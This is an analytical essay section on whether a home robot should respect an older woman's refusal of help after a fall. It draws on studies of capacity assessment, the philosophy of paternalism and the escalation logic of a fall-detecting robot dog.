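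Assessors also disagree with one another. In *Measuring Agreement Among Prehospital Providers and Physicians in Patient Capacity Determination*, O'Connor, Porter and colleagues (2020) had 139 ambulance staff and 28 emergency doctors listen to 30 calls between crews and supervising doctors and decide whether each patient had the capacity to refuse. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.31 among the doctors and 0.30 among the ambulance staff.

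If listeners judged half of the patients capable overall, a kappa of 0.30 would mean that two listeners agreed about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The calls probably included more hard cases than ordinary work does, since crews tend to ring a doctor when they are unsure. The listeners also couldn't see the patients, but a clinician who hears the woman's answers through a robot would be in much the same position.

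A hospital study suggests that people notice obvious incapacity but often miss less obvious cases. Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, examined 195 patients on a medical ward in Lausanne. Of the 52 (27%) who lacked capacity, 38 were obvious cases because they were unconscious or had severe cognitive impairment. A senior psychiatrist identified the other 14. The reported percentages imply that experienced clinicians recognised eight of those 14 and wrongly doubted five capable patients. A questionnaire designed to assess capacity identified only five of the 14 and wrongly flagged 12 capable patients.

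The woman is much less likely to lack capacity than a patient on that ward. McNeilly and colleagues describe incapacity as rare among healthy older adults, and a 2026 paper on automated screening, discussed below, cites an estimate of 2.8%. The legal presumption of capacity is therefore usually correct for someone like her, though this is less certain if she fell because of an acute illness or has hit her head.

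### Whether riskier refusals need more capacity

Clinicians tend to examine a refusal more closely when more is at stake. A writer in the trade magazine EMS World says that in hospital, a patient whose decision may lead to death must demonstrate an extraordinary capacity to make that decision. He adds that EMS crews may not have time for such a thorough evaluation. Joynt and Schwarz recommend a formal assessment when the stakes are high.

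In *Deciding for Others*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock (1989) gave the best-known defence of requiring more capacity for riskier decisions. They treat capacity as a threshold, so a person either has enough ability for a particular decision or does not. Setting the threshold too high means overriding people who could have decided for themselves, while setting it too low means leaving people to suffer from choices they couldn't really make. The second mistake is worse when the choice is more dangerous, so Buchanan and Brock raise the threshold with the risk, which others call a sliding scale.

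A simplified version of the argument uses probabilities instead of levels of ability. Let *p* be the probability that the woman lacks capacity, *H* the expected harm of accepting her refusal if she does, and *W* the wrong of overriding her if she doesn't. Overriding her is the lesser expected evil when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* ÷ (*H* + *W*)

If *H* and *W* are equal, the assessor should override her only if she is more likely than not to lack capacity. If *H* is nine times *W*, a 10% chance that she lacks capacity is enough. The English standard of proof stays at "more likely than not" however great the danger, so on this simple model it matches the sliding scale only when the two mistakes are equally bad.

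Under the sliding scale, the woman might have enough capacity to accept an ambulance but not enough to refuse one, because going to hospital is usually safer than staying at home with a possible bleed. Mark Wicclair objected to this in *Patient Decision-Making Capacity and Risk* (1991). She has to understand the same facts whether she says yes or no, so it is hard to see how her answer could change whether she is able to give it. In practice, an assessor who dislikes her choice could call it risky, demand more capacity and then find that she falls short, so her right to make unwise decisions might not cover very unwise ones.

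Brock replied the same year that accepting and refusing treatment are different choices with different consequences, so it isn't absurd to set a higher standard of capacity for one than for the other. On his view, the assessor must still examine how the patient reasons, and may not judge her incapable just because her conclusion is unwelcome. A lifelong Jehovah's Witness who calmly refuses a blood transfusion can meet even a very high standard.

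I think that is a fair answer to the charge that the scale is incoherent, but it does less about abuse.

An assessor still has to estimate *H* and *W*, and someone who thinks hospital is obviously the right choice will probably overestimate *H* and underestimate *W*. A safer version keeps the four abilities the same for every decision and lets the stakes determine only how carefully the assessor checks for them. A dangerous refusal would then justify more questions, but the woman would fail only if her answers were poor.

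The risk also depends on what she is refusing. Refusing to let the robot look at the back of her head carries little risk by itself, so a plain "no, thank you" should be enough. Refusing an ambulance after a blow to the head and a blackout calls for a proper conversation.

### What a robot could ask

A robot could ask the four questions in ordinary language. It would first explain the risk without exaggerating it. Patrick criticises the habit of telling every patient that they could die, which is often an exaggeration and may not persuade anyone. If the woman has hit her head, the robot might say that older people sometimes bleed slowly inside the skull without feeling it, that this does not happen to most of them, and that a hospital could check.

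It would then ask her to repeat this in her own words, as crews do in Maryland. A person can echo a sentence without understanding it, so a follow-up question about her own plans, such as "What would you do if you started being sick tonight?", is more informative. The robot could return to the subject ten minutes later to see whether she remembers the warning and still wants the same thing, since Barghout and colleagues include consistency over time in their definition of capacity.

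The questions could also lead to a worse decision. *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, a paper on using language models to obtain medical consent, warns that using such a system adds to a patient's mental workload and may impair the decision-making it is meant to support. Patients may also click through the process just to get it over with. A shaken woman might agree with whatever the robot says to make it stop talking.

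She may also refuse to answer. "Leave me alone" is a normal response to being questioned in her own kitchen, and because English law presumes that she has capacity, it does not prove that she lacks it. A robot that counted silence as failure would make her prove her capacity before she could refuse help, which she already has the right to do. It could reasonably give more weight to silence if she had also been slurring her words or repeating the same question.

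As with signs of injury, the robot should describe the refusal to a clinician instead of judging it, and include the person's exact words and what it had told them. Doctors who supervise crews by phone have some guidance for judging refusals remotely. In a 2024 study summarised by the University of Maryland, Carrillo and colleagues asked 19 physicians to agree on the steps and turned the results into a worksheet. The steps reflect expert opinion, and there was no nationally recognised protocol for the task.

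Contacting a clinician may itself go against "don't call anyone." The robot could ask permission separately, for example, "May I let a nurse listen to this?" She might well agree to that even if she would refuse an ambulance.

### Automated screening for impaired capacity

Recent attempts to automate part of this judgement have used written records. *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* (Sandlin, Arze and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to flag patients aged 65 and over whose capacity a clinician should check. The model combines vital signs, urgency, how the patient arrived, and the main complaint, which ChatGPT sorted into categories. The data came from 51,195 patients at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019.

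Three clinicians reviewed the charts of 2,000 patients to provide a standard for comparison. They agreed that 373 had capacity and 335 lacked it, and classed the other 1,292 as uncertain. Sandlin and colleagues then tested the model on 284 of the patients with a definite label.

| | Lacked capacity | Had capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 37 | 7 |
| **Not flagged** | 97 | 143 |

The model missed 97 of the 134 patients who lacked capacity, partly because the researchers limited it to flagging about 15% of all patients to keep false alarms low. A flag multiplies the odds of incapacity by about 5.9, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by 0.76, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that someone has capacity.

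Of the patients the model flagged in the test, 84% lacked capacity. (The paper prints a slightly lower figure that doesn't match its own counts.) But almost half of all the test patients lacked capacity. If only 2.8% did, as among healthy older people, about 15% of those flagged would lack it, and a robot using the model would wrongly doubt roughly six people for each one it doubted correctly.

Even these results probably overstate the model's performance. The test left out patients whose capacity was uncertain, the ones clinicians would most want help with. The reviewers also relied on some of the same information as the model. The main complaint suggested impaired capacity in 333 of the 335 patients they classed as lacking it and in none of the 373 they classed as having it. The model may therefore have learned to reproduce the reviewers' reading of the chart. Nobody assessed these patients'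 capacity at the bedside for the study, and Sandlin and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

Language models have done better at a related task. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet written summaries of 234 people whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment. The models had to choose between full guardianship, three more limited or specialised measures, and no guardianship. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, matching a medical board's recommendation in 86% of cases, compared with 66% for always choosing full guardianship.

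The models did worst in borderline cases. In 27 cases, the board had recommended a measure that people request for themselves because of old age, disability or serious illness. The models chose this measure in only about 30% of those cases and mostly chose full guardianship instead. Aydogan and colleagues suggest that the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had. The summaries also omitted whether the person had asked for guardianship, so the models lacked a legally decisive fact.

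Software can also find signs of cognitive impairment in medical notes. *Natural language processing of electronic health records* (Shankar, Bundele and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) reviewed 18 studies and found a median sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 96%. But many people with mild or moderate impairment can still make their own decisions, so a robot that treated such a result as proof of incapacity would take the choice to refuse help away from people who could make it.

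All of this software worked from what clinicians had already written. A robot in a kitchen would have to get the answers itself from someone who may be frightened, hard of hearing or annoyed, and none of these studies tested that.

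## When acting against a refusal respects or violates autonomy

Suppose the woman in the kitchen has capacity. She repeats the robot's warning about slow bleeding in her own words, explains why she would rather stay at home, and still says "don't call anyone." The argument for doing as she asks is short:

1. A capable adult has authority over her own body and over who learns about her health.
2. Calling for help against her word overrides that authority.
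3. Nobody else is in danger if she stays at home.
4. Therefore the robot must accept her refusal.

The argument also assumes, without stating it, that only danger to other people can justify overriding a capable adult. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended something close to this. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, quotes him as saying that a life someone risks "belongs to him and to no one else", so that person must decide what to do with it. Feinberg wrote mainly about what the criminal law may forbid, but Arneson thinks the same right, taken seriously, would forbid a man from holding back a suicidal brother who had voluntarily chosen to jump off a roof. Many people who like the argument in the kitchen case would reject that conclusion.

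The third premise, that the refusal puts no one else at risk, is usually true after a fall at home, but the robot should check. The person may have left a pan on the stove, or have a husband who can't manage without her. If someone hit her, that person may hit someone else. The robot would then have a reason to act besides her own good, although it can often deal with the danger without calling anyone to her, for example by turning off the stove.

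### Whether a call overrides her refusal

The second premise is easier to doubt. Calling an ambulance brings a crew who can judge injuries and capacity better than the robot can, but the call itself is not treatment, and she is free to send the crew away. In Maryland, for example, a capable patient may decline even an examination. Patrick notes that this happens all the time after car crashes, when passing drivers call an ambulance that nobody in the cars wants. So the robot might only be passing the decision on to someone else.

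But by calling, the robot does several things she has asked it not to do. It brings strangers into her home, tells them about her fall and perhaps her medicines, and may leave her with a bill. *The Impact of Online Medical Control Physician Involvement on Outcomes for Calls* (Potter, 2024), a medical student's project, reviewed 164 patients around Portland, Oregon, who had declined transport and whose crews had called a doctor about it. The most common main reason, given for 83 of them, was that they did not want a medical evaluation, and another 13 were mainly worried about the cost. For someone who does not want an evaluation, the crew's arrival is much of what she is refusing.

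She also can't be sure that the crew will leave when she asks. Fifty-two of the Portland patients eventually went to hospital, and crews restrained seven of them, most often with drugs. Restraint is generally for patients who lack capacity, but clinicians often disagree about who does. A robot that calls an ambulance therefore exposes a capable woman to a small risk that a stranger will judge her incapable. The risk is presumably much lower in an ordinary call, because crews tend to ring a doctor about the difficult cases.

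So making the call overrides her refusal of it, but she can still refuse treatment. This is a smaller wrong than taking her to hospital by force, and a larger one than asking her a second question.

### The man on the unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if harm is possible and not certain, only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Others should warn him and then let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

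A woman with a bleed she can't feel is a lot like the man about to cross Mill's unsafe bridge. She doesn't know about the danger, and she doesn't want to die of it. But the robot has time to warn her, and it doesn't know that she is bleeding. In the two studies of older patients who all had scans, only about 2% to 5% of those without symptoms had bleeding inside the skull. On Mill's view, she is entitled to a warning and may then do as she likes.

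Mill's discussion of poisons helps show how far the warning may go. He thought the law could require a label on a bottle of poison, because no buyer can wish not to know what is in it. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison expensive or impossible to get for people with a good use for it. By the same reasoning, the robot may tell the woman about painless head injuries even if she hasn't asked, but may not insist that she see a doctor before it leaves her alone. Mill was a little too confident about the label, since some people do prefer not to know about risks to their health, and the warning might keep her awake all night. But that seems a small harm compared with the benefit of being able to make an informed decision.

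#### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone for her own good and without her consent. Soft paternalism allows this only when her choice may be uninformed or not truly her own. Hard paternalism allows it even when she is informed and capable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* illustrates the difference with a version of Mill's example in which a man about to cross an unsafe bridge speaks only Japanese and can't understand a warning. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him go. A hard paternalist might still stop him.

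The encyclopedia also distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. A man who jumps out of a window because he expects to float down is mistaken about a fact. Someone who would restrain him might not restrain a man who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. The robot can correct the woman if she believes that a serious head injury always hurts, but not if she would rather risk dying at home than spend a week in hospital, because that is a preference and not a factual mistake.

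Sometimes it is hard to tell whether acting against a refusal respects or violates a person's autonomy. *Paternalism* (Grill, 2012) describes a person who agrees that treatment would do her more good than harm but refuses it out of fear, or to spare her family the expense. Her own values might favour treatment, yet she has made no factual mistake. The robot could ask what frightens her, or find out what an ambulance would cost, but a soft paternalist would have no obvious reason to go further.

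#### Whether the checking ever ends

Some doubt about her choice will always remain, so a robot could use soft paternalism to justify interfering indefinitely. Feinberg's theory seems to encourage this. According to Arneson, Feinberg asked only that a choice be "voluntary enough", but he raised the standard as the possible harm became larger and less reversible. Grill warns that the standard for giving up one's life could be so high that nobody could ever be sure a person had met it. The robot could then keep questioning and watching her until she gave in, on the grounds that it was still checking whether her choice was voluntary.

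The reply is that soft paternalism permits interference only until its purpose is achieved. In the encyclopedia's account of Feinberg, others may step in to inform a person or point out flaws in her reasoning, but they must respect a voluntary choice once she makes one. Arneson's earlier article, *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), quotes Feinberg as allowing only "temporary intervention" where a person's conduct is not clearly nonvoluntary. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* reads Mill the same way, with the man's ignorance of the bridge's danger justifying only a temporary stop. Once the woman knows the danger and has shown that she can weigh it, a soft paternalist has no reason to interfere.

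This is a good reply only if the robot decides in advance what to ask and what answers will be enough, and stops asking once she has given them. Grill points out that someone who keeps calling a choice involuntary just because its consequences look bad is imposing their own idea of what is reasonable. The robot could start asking again if it had a new reason for doubt, for instance if she began to slur her words.

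Even checking a refusal is intrusive. Grill observes that people may object to outside involvement in their private lives when they are confused or mistaken, particularly if little is at stake. A careless choice may also be in character for someone who has always been careless. If a woman with a bruised knee declines an ice pack, the robot shouldn't question her at length about her reasons.

#### The case for overriding a capable refusal

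Arneson rejects Feinberg's position and calls absolute opposition to paternalism "fanaticism". He argues that every right can be infringed in trivial ways. Stealing someone's spare shirt button, for example, violates their right to property only slightly. In his view, people should interfere when the interference is slight and the good at stake is enormous. A single unwanted phone call that saves someone's life seems to be such a case.

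But the robot doesn't know that the call would save her life. Suppose, hypothetically, that 3 in every 100 women who answer as she does are bleeding, and that going to hospital would save one of the three. The robot would then override 100 capable refusals to save one life. Many people would accept that trade if each override were a brief call to a nurse. It would look much worse if each override brought an ambulance and a few ended in restraint. Arneson's argument is therefore strongest for the mildest steps.

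Grill thinks the most promising defence of a general rule against paternalism is that people who interfere are often selfish or incompetent, especially in institutions, and that each justified case sets a precedent for unjustified ones. That worry applies strongly to robots, because a manufacturer could install the same rule in thousands of homes. People who learned that the robot always calls for help might also switch it off or hide their falls from it, and then it couldn't help them. Even the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism, requires an intervention to meet seven conditions.

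### What each step takes from her

A robot has more options than accepting the person's answer or calling an ambulance. The table orders the possible steps by how much each usually limits the person's autonomy.

| Step | What it takes from her | Compatible with a capable, informed refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again | A few minutes of peace | Yes, once or twice |
| Staying near | Some privacy | Yes, until she sends the robot away |
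| Telling a remote operator | Control over who knows about the fall | Only if she agrees |
| Contacting someone she chose | Control over what family or friends know | Only if she agrees |
| Calling an ambulance | Privacy at home, perhaps money, possibly her liberty | No |
| Blocking or holding her | Her freedom to move | No |

If a person says "Don't call anyone," the robot can respect her wishes and still explain the risk, ask whether that changes her mind, and offer to stay in the room. If she tells it to go away, it should go, although it could ask whether it may check on her again in an hour.

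Staying near the woman may be intrusive, particularly if the robot has a camera. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes a study by Kim and colleagues of an older adult who needs monitoring for falls in the bathroom but wants privacy. Medical staff put more weight on the person's dignity and would have respected a request to stop filming. Caregivers saw the observation as part of their job, even if it infringed on dignity. Kim and colleagues then designed software that analyses how joints move instead of storing the video. A robot that watches the woman's walk could do the same, and would then have less information about her to disclose.

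The robot needs permission from the woman who fell before it contacts a remote operator, because she has told it not to call anyone. Although nobody would come to the house, the operator is still a person who would learn about her fall.

The order of the middle steps also depends on the person. As the first section described, some older people hide falls from their children, while others are afraid of hospital. A woman who dreads being moved into a care home may prefer a paramedic she will never see again to a daughter who has been looking into care homes for her. It would help if the robot had asked her, before any fall, whom to contact first.

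If her capacity is in doubt, the robot may have to use steps further down the table, but it should still start with the mildest one that could settle the doubt. It can skip steps if waiting would be dangerous, for example if she collapses. Blocking her path could be justified in a case close to Mill's original one, such as when she is walking towards an open cellar door she hasn't noticed and there is no time to shout. Holding her is harder to justify, partly because a robot that grabs a 78-year-old could break her wrist.

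### Persuasion

Persuasion is hard to place in the table, because at its best it leaves her autonomy intact. Mill lists advice, instruction and persuasion among the things others may do for a person's own good. The robot can give her reasons to go to hospital, and she can still refuse.

That holds only if the reasons are honest. Arneson imagines exaggerating the dangers of smoking to a woman called Sally so that she will quit. The liar has replaced Sally's view of what matters with his own, even though Sally seems to make the decision. The robot would do the same if it told the woman that she would probably die without a scan.

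It also matters who does the persuading. Patrick advises crews to ask relatives, police officers or other first responders for help in changing a patient's mind. A daughter may know what her mother is really worried about. Involving a police officer is more troubling, because a patient may agree out of fear of what will happen if he doesn't. It could also backfire with someone like Patrick's fictional overdose patient, who refuses to go to hospital for fear of a drugs charge.

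A robot could also influence her by how it presents the choice. "I'll ring a nurse in one minute unless you say no" makes the call the default, the kind of arrangement that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a nudge. She can still stop the call if she hears the sentence and can answer in time, but someone who is deaf, dazed or slow to speak could lose that choice. If she has already clearly said "don't call anyone", she has said no before the countdown begins.

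#### Whether doctors change patients' minds

The evidence on persuasion by telephone is mixed. Patrick says that a doctor's input makes patients significantly more likely to accept transport, and two older studies discussed in the second section suggest the same. But Potter found no difference. Of the 107 Portland patients who spoke to a doctor, 33 went to hospital (31%), compared with 19 of the 57 who did not speak to one (33%).

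The doctor's recommendation seemed to matter far more. All 37 patients went when the doctor recommended transport, but only 15 of 127 went when the doctor granted the refusal. The first figure probably overstates how often doctors persuaded patients. A doctor who failed to persuade a patient may have ended the call by granting the refusal, which would have put that patient in the second group. Some of the 37 were presumably also among the seven patients whom crews restrained rather than persuaded. Potter also relied on the plan at the end of each call, and some patients may have changed their minds afterwards.

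Wake Forest University in North Carolina is running a trial that should give clearer results. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Physician Engagement in EMS Transport Refusal Rates* lists a target of 250 adults who want to refuse transport and whose ambulance crew has already contacted a doctor. According to Biotech Hunter, the researchers assign whole months, not individual patients, to either a conversation with the doctor or usual care. Clinical Trials Finder lists a start date of 12 April 2026, and Tundra Space lists a planned finish in November. No results seem to be available yet.

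The trial is fairly small. If about a third of patients go to hospital without speaking to a doctor, as in Portland, a trial of 250 could reliably detect only a rise to about half. Grouping patients by month makes a difference harder to detect, and so does a sensible safety rule that lets doctors speak to patients in the usual-care months if they think it important. The trial also leaves out people who lack capacity and people who won't talk to the doctor. Its main limitation is that it measures only whether patients refuse less often. A drop in refusals could mean that the calls helped patients understand the risk or just wore them down.

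### Disbelief as a wrong in itself

The robot might wrong a person by disbelieving her, even if it then does exactly as she asks. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. One of her examples is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury will not believe. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd applied the idea to medicine in 2014, arguing that ill people are especially vulnerable to testimonial injustice because others may assume that illness has made them confused or overemotional.

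Carel and Kidd wrote mostly about patients whose complaints clinicians dismiss, whereas the woman in the kitchen says that nothing is wrong. But someone could dismiss her for the same reason, seeing her as an old lady who doesn't know what is good for her.

Bayes' rule helps to separate prejudice from ordinary caution. A person's age affects the base rate, because older people who fall are more often seriously hurt, but it does not by itself show that their answer is less reliable. If the robot starts with a risk of 10% for a woman of 78 and 2% for a woman of 30, and halves both when they say they are fine, it has given their answers equal weight. It still assigns the older woman a higher risk, but only because her starting risk was higher. If it halves the risk only for the younger woman, it has discounted the older woman's answer because of her age. Dementia is more common at 78, but the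 robot can check her for signs of confusion instead of assuming them.

Grill considers a related idea, that interfering with someone for her own good is an insult on top of the interference. He points out that this oddly implies it would be better to interfere with her on a whim than out of concern for her. The insult probably comes from the suggestion that she is lying or foolish, not from the concern, and the robot can avoid suggesting either. It can say "Some head injuries don't hurt at first," which casts doubt on what anyone could know so soon after a fall, instead of asking "Are you sure you're telling me the truth?", which casts doubt on her honesty.

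### Consent given in advance

She could have told the robot months ago, "If I ever hit my head, ring my daughter, even if I tell you not to." Grill compares such arrangements to Odysseus having his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. When he heard the song, he wanted them to untie him, but they refused, as he had told them to. Grill explains that, on the usual view, the sailors were not being paternalistic, or at most were helping Odysseus to be paternalistic towards himself.

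The instruction is easiest to follow if she is now confused, because she foresaw that she might not be able to decide and chose who should be told. It is harder to follow if she is thinking clearly and no longer wants the call. Arneson explains that, on Feinberg's view, people may bind their future selves by a voluntary choice, which would favour the old instruction. Medical practice mostly favours the person's current wishes. Grill notes that research volunteers may withdraw at any time, and Patrick says that patients who have refused an ambulance may also change their minds. Grill regards the question of when others may hold people to an earlier choice as open and difficult.

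The comparison with Odysseus is closest if she predicted what in particular would distort her judgement, for example by saying "I'll be embarrassed and say no." If she only ticked a box that lets the robot "contact others where appropriate", she made no such prediction, and she may not remember ticking it. Mill defended signatures and witnesses for contracts because they provide evidence if the parties later dispute the agreement. Similar formalities would make sense here, since the robot's maker might otherwise claim she consented when she never really did. She could also decide at the start how hard the instruction should be to cancel, for example by requiring a day's notice.

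The robot shouldn't treat a guess that the woman will be grateful later as advance consent. Arneson gives the example of young smokers who know that older people often regret having started. Stopping them now is no less paternalistic because they will regret smoking later. In the same way, predicting that the woman will be grateful tomorrow doesn't mean she has consented.

Her refusal can also apply to what happens later. If she turned down an ambulance because she felt well, and an hour later she can't speak, that reason no longer holds and the robot should call. But if she said, while capable and informed, "even if I collapse, I want to stay here," calling would override her decision. The robot would need to be very sure she meant this before deciding not to call.

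### When the robot caused the injury

If the robot knocked a person over, their "I'm fine" is convenient for the company that made the robot, because without a call for help there may be no record of an injury. Mill thought that advice becomes suspect when the adviser profits from it, and the same suspicion applies to a robot that reassures a person it has just hit.

A company can also have an interest in its robot calling an ambulance too often. Patrick thinks crews who tell patients they could die are sometimes protecting themselves against legal trouble. For the same reason, a manufacturer might make its robot call an ambulance after every stumble and leave the customer to pay.

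The conflict of interest doesn't reduce her right to refuse help, but it makes the robot a poor judge of her injuries and capacity. The robot should tell her plainly that it hit her and offer to connect her to someone independent of the company. It also has a reason to report the accident, because a robot that has knocked over one person may knock over another. That reason doesn't depend on her good, so her refusal alone doesn't decide whether the robot should report. But the robot can stop moving and report a collision without giving her name or sending anyone to her door.

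Robots that let users overrule them create another risk. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose that a person who overrides a robot's objection should knowingly accept liability for the consequences. This is reasonable for a passenger who orders a robot taxi to make an illegal turn. It would be a bad rule for a woman the robot has just injured, because the robot's company could treat "I'm fine, don't call anyone" as a promise not to complain, when she has only refused an ambulance and hasn't said who should pay for a broken wrist.

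The robot may also serve someone other than the woman it is questioning. If the man who struck her owns the robot or is the emergency contact she once chose, either accepting her statement that she is uninjured or calling her contact could help him.

### What robot ethicists say about disobedience

The ethicists Tom Sorell and Heather Draper proposed six values for robot companions of older people living at home: autonomy, safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness. According to Zhong and Schmiedel, Sorell and Draper put autonomy first. Focus groups of older adults and carers in several countries later discussed scenarios in which the values conflicted, and mostly agreed with putting autonomy first, except where safety was at risk. A possible head injury puts safety at risk, so the focus groups' views do not clearly support accepting the woman's refusal. The participants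 were also discussing imagined cases, and people may be more willing to put safety first when someone else is refusing.

In another study that Zhong and Schmiedel describe, experts from the care and robot industries ranked autonomy below technological innovation and benefits to health and labour. If those experts set a robot's rules, they may give a refusal less weight than the robot's users would.

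Zhong and Schmiedel's own study took place in a nursing home that was considering a robot to remind residents of therapy sessions and guide them there. They interviewed residents, staff and relatives and held two focus groups. For each of the robot's tasks, participants picked the three most important of 14 values. They valued autonomy and safety, but also calmness, which earlier research had largely overlooked. Calmness seems relevant to a robot questioning someone who has just fallen. But only five of the 23 participants were residents, and nobody asked them about refusing emergency help.

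Engineers have mostly studied robots that refuse to do something. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal, describes a resident called Mohammed, who has breathing problems and asks a robot for a bag that may contain cigarettes. The robot checks the request against a fixed goal of keeping him healthy, declines, explains why, and suggests chewing gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes Mohammed shares the goal, when he might prefer to smoke. A robot with the same fixed goal could override the woman whenever it judged her refusal unhealthy. That would intrude on her more than the robot intrudes on Mohammed, because calling an ambulance brings people into her home, while declining to fetch a bag only withholds help.

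Slavkovik and colleagues give the user more authority. They argue that a person should be able to overrule a robot that disobeys her order because it is unsafe for her. She should not be able to do so if the order endangers other people, because they haven't consented to the risk. By this standard, the woman may overrule a robot that is about to call for help on her behalf.

One of their own examples seems to contradict this. A blind man tells his robot guide dog to cross at a green light while a driver is running a red light. Slavkovik and colleagues say he should have no power to overrule the robot's refusal, although he is the one in danger. Mill's bridge example may reconcile the two cases, because the man doesn't know about the car and there is no time to tell him, whereas the woman has heard the warning and has had time to think about it.

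If a person doesn't learn that the robot has called for help until the crew arrives, her power to overrule it is of little use. The robot would have to tell her what it was about to do, and why, while she could still stop it.

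## How existing robots and devices treat the answer "I'm okay"

When a robot dog developed at UNSW Sydney detects a possible fall, it asks "Are you okay?" and waits up to a minute before raising the alarm. If the person says "okay", it goes back to what it was doing without raising the alarm. Smartwatches, phones and other experimental robots mostly treat the answer the same way. The main exception is European cars, which call the emergency number after a severe crash without asking anyone.

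### A robot dog that asks and waits

*From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a home companion for older people built on the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. Software on a laptop checks input from a webcam and a microphone for four signs of trouble and gives each a weight.

| Sign | What the software detects | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | The body drops by more than 30% of the picture's height within 1.2 seconds | 0.55 |
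| Distress speech | A phrase such as "I fell", "I feel dizzy" or "I cannot get up" | 0.50 |
| Lying | The body stays low and horizontal for 5 seconds | 0.35 |
| Eye closure | The eyes stay almost shut for 5 seconds | 0.25 |

The software adds the weights of the signs that are present and caps the total at 1:

*R* = min(1, 0.55 × fall + 0.35 × lying + 0.25 × eye closure + 0.50 × distress speech)

Each sign counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A score from 0.50 up to 0.70 gives the person 60 seconds to answer, a score from 0.70 up to 0.90 gives 40 seconds, and anything higher gives 20. Lying down or having closed eyes scores less than 0.50 on its own, but either one still starts a check with a 60-second wait. A score of 0.90 does not mean a 90% chance of an emergency. Meng and colleagues chose the weights by hand and say that nobody has calibrated them.

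At the start of a check the robot stops moving, raises its body slightly, turns a light yellow and asks its question. The word "help", or a button marked HELP, raises the alarm at once. Otherwise the robot waits, and new evidence can only shorten the wait:

new deadline = the earlier of the current deadline and (the time now + the wait for the current score)

The deadline doesn't change when evidence expires. A fall counts towards the score for only 30 seconds, so after a fall with no other signs, the score returns to zero halfway through the wait. The alarm still sounds at 60 seconds unless the person answers. This is sensible because a person who has fallen out of the camera's view is in no less danger.

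Suppose the woman in the kitchen falls and stays on the floor. The fall gives a score of 0.55 and a deadline of 60 seconds. In the researchers' staged trials, the software registered that the person was lying down about seven seconds after the fall, which raised the score to 0.90 and cut the wait to 20 seconds, so the alarm would sound about 27 seconds after the fall. At 15 seconds she says "okay". The software deletes the fall from its evidence, ignores the lying-down signal until she is no longer lying down, and returns the robot to companion mode while she is still on the floor. If she had kept quiet, the alarm would have sounded about 12 seconds later.

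The robot therefore always escalates if the person is silent and never does if they say they are okay, whether the score is 0.55 or 1. Under Bayes' rule, this treats "okay" as having a likelihood ratio of zero, which would be correct only if no injured person ever said it. The ambulance and hospital studies suggest a ratio closer to 0.5.

The design is defensible, since Meng and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who can't call for help because of a stroke, a cardiac arrest or a loss of consciousness. Someone who answers the question has shown that she is awake and can speak, so for that purpose her answer is very good evidence. But the robot also uses the same one-word answer to decide whether she is hurt, and it is much weaker evidence about a broken hip or a slow bleed inside the skull, since people with either can usually talk.

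The robot keeps watching her after she answers. A second fall or a distress phrase starts another check. Under the published rules, closed eyes should too, provided they were open when she said "okay", because the software suppresses only the signs that are active at that moment. If she passed out a few minutes later with her face towards the camera, the robot should ask again and raise the alarm after a minute of silence. But Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the camera may not see the face of someone lying on the floor. The four signs also don't include slurred speech or a repeated question, so the robot could miss a woman who became confused with her eyes open.

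Ending a check is also much easier than ending an alarm. A single "okay" ends the check, even if the user mumbles it one second before the deadline. Once the alarm has started, "okay" has no effect, and the user must say "reset" twice within ten seconds, so that one accidental command can't cancel the alarm. The speech software listens for the word "okay" itself, and Meng and colleagues don't explain how it handles "I'm not okay."

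#### What the tests covered

In 105 automated trials, the researchers fed made-up evidence to the software and checked the scores, waits and deadlines. All 105 gave the expected result. In another 25 trials, one researcher acted out five situations in a laboratory, five times each, about 1.2 metres from a fixed camera.

| What the researcher did | Average time to the alarm |
|---|---|
| Fell and sat with eyes open | 60.0 seconds |
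| Closed their eyes | 60.0 seconds |
| Lay down | 60.0 seconds |
| Fell, then closed their eyes | 45.8 seconds |
| Fell, then lay down | 26.9 seconds |

These times start when the software receives the first sign. They exclude the time the camera system takes to recognise a fall and the time a text message takes to reach a relative.

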